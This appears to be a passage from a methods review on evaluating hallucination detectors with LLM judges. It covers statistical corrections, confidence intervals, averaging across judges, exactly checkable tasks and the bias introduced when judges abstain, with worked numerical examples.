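In experiments on the multiple-choice test MMLU, using model judges reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot replies on MT-Bench, the reduction was always less than a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues also report that in earlier applications, PPI rarely did better than collecting 1.5 times as many human labels.

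These results apply less directly to hallucination tests that give the judge a reference answer. Checking whether "Spain" matches the reference answer "Portugal" is far easier than answering the question, so a judge can be right much more often than the model it grades. If 20% of answers were false, and a judge caught 95% of the false answers and accepted 99% of the correct ones, combining its labels with 200 human labels would give an estimate about as precise as 1,800 human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues recognise an exception for tasks where judging is substantially easier than answering.

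### Reporting the result

Lee and colleagues simulated the usual practice of reporting a judge's raw score with an interval that reflects only the number of test answers. The interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. Intervals that also included the uncertainty from an audit of 200 answers contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. With real Chatbot Arena votes and a tenth of the data reserved for the audit, these wider intervals spanned 18 to 27 points, so many published differences between models would fall within them.

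Fiedler recommends that papers state whether a figure is raw or corrected, which correction they used, how many human labels it rests on and whether several systems shared those labels. Papers should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and say whether the main interval accounts for variation across repeated judge runs as well as the choice of questions. If J is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

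These corrections apply to rates, not to a detector's AUROC. If label errors were unrelated to the detector's scores, a researcher could correct the AUROC by reversing the formula from the section on detector scores. In that section's eight-answer example, both the length counter and the truth detector had a measured AUROC of 0.83. Reversing the formula would raise both to 1.00, although the length counter's true AUROC was 0.50. The safe alternative is to calculate AUROC on human labels alone. With 40 false and 160 correct answers, however, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of about ±0.09, which is larger than many differences between detectors.

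### Averaging over judges and prompts

Researchers who can't get enough human labels can at least reduce the effect of choosing one judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues label the same answers with several combinations of judge and prompt, calculate the detector's AUROC for each, and average the results. With four judges, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC was about half that with a single judge, as expected if their errors were independent. Using more than about ten calls brought little further benefit.

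Averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges. If every judge rejects long correct answers, a method that only counts answer length will get too high an AUROC from each judge and from their average. Averaging also does not settle a disagreement about the criterion. The three judges in ASSERT passed between 80% and 95% of the same transcripts, and their average of about 86% would not show which judge was closest to the judgments of careful people.

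Ba and colleagues try to find, without human labels, the errors that a panel of judges shares. Their risk score combines how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge's verdict departs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and how much the verdicts change when the answers swap places or the instructions change. On HaluEval, the majority vote's error rate fell from the 19% mentioned earlier to 8% in the half of the items with the lowest risk scores. A simpler measure based on the judges' uncertainty did almost as well. Some errors remained, so people still need to check some verdicts even when the panel is confident and stable.

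### Tasks with exactly checkable answers

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can check the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues use BigCodeBench, where unit tests run the model's code, and COLLIE, where a program checks whether a text meets constraints on its form. Bronder's text adventure, described earlier, can be checked the same way. These labels don't vary between runs and aren't biased toward a particular style, but incomplete unit tests can pass faulty code.

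COLLIE can also be used to test the judges. Comparing an answer with a reference is misleading on COLLIE, because two texts can meet the same constraints and have completely different meanings. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced detector rankings that correlated with those from exact checking.

But success on these tasks may not carry over to factual questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the best detectors differ by task; EigenScore did well on code but was rarely among the best on question answering. Exact tasks can therefore show, without relying on a biased labeler, whether a detector works on some tasks, but a study of factual hallucinations still needs labels for factual answers.

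### Judges that abstain or look for evidence

A judge can also leave answers unlabeled when its uncertainty is high. Badshah and colleagues have a judge first give a verdict from memory. If its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, it searches the web and tries again, and if its uncertainty is still too high, it abstains. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a permitted error rate of 20%, it accepted about 45% of its TriviaQA verdicts without a search.

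Badshah and colleagues use answers with known labels to choose thresholds that keep an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts below a set limit. For example, 10 errors in 100 accepted verdicts give a 95% upper bound of about 16%, which would meet a limit of 20% but not one of 10%. The proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs of thresholds for the best one, so they also report a stricter version that accounts for the search.

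The guarantee is relative to the labels used for calibration, which in these experiments came from exact matching, word overlap with a cutoff of 0.5, or another language model. A low error rate therefore means agreement with one of those labelers. A 20% error limit is also loose for measuring hallucinations, because if all the errors went in one direction, the reported hallucination rate among accepted answers could be off by 20 percentage points.

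Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, examine an assumption behind a similar method by Jung and colleagues, in which the judge compares two replies. That method accepts verdicts from most to least confident until the error bound reaches its limit. It assumes that errors become more common as confidence falls, but with GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with people did not always rise with confidence. Jin and colleagues instead train a small network to rank verdicts by how likely people are to agree with them, and this ranking met the target level of agreement more often.

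A study that drops the answers its judge abstains on can report a misleading result, even if all the remaining labels are correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are false. The judge correctly labels 700 answers, 70 of which are false, and abstains on the other 300, 130 of which are false. The study then reports a hallucination rate of 10%, when the true rate is 20%. Dorner and colleagues warn that abstention can also bias comparisons between models if it is related to how well each model performs. Dropping answers may also raise a detector's AUROC, because answers that are hard to judge are often hard for the detector to classify.

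The number of abstentions limits the range of possible true rates, which in this example runs from 7%, if all 300 unlabelled answers are correct, to 37%, if they are all false. Badshah and colleagues mark such answers for human review, but in their experiments they exclude them without reviewing them. If people labelled a random 100 of the 300 and found 43 false, the estimate for the full set would be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 43% ≈ 20%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A real judge would also make mistakes on the 700 answers it labelled, so some of the human labels should go to those.
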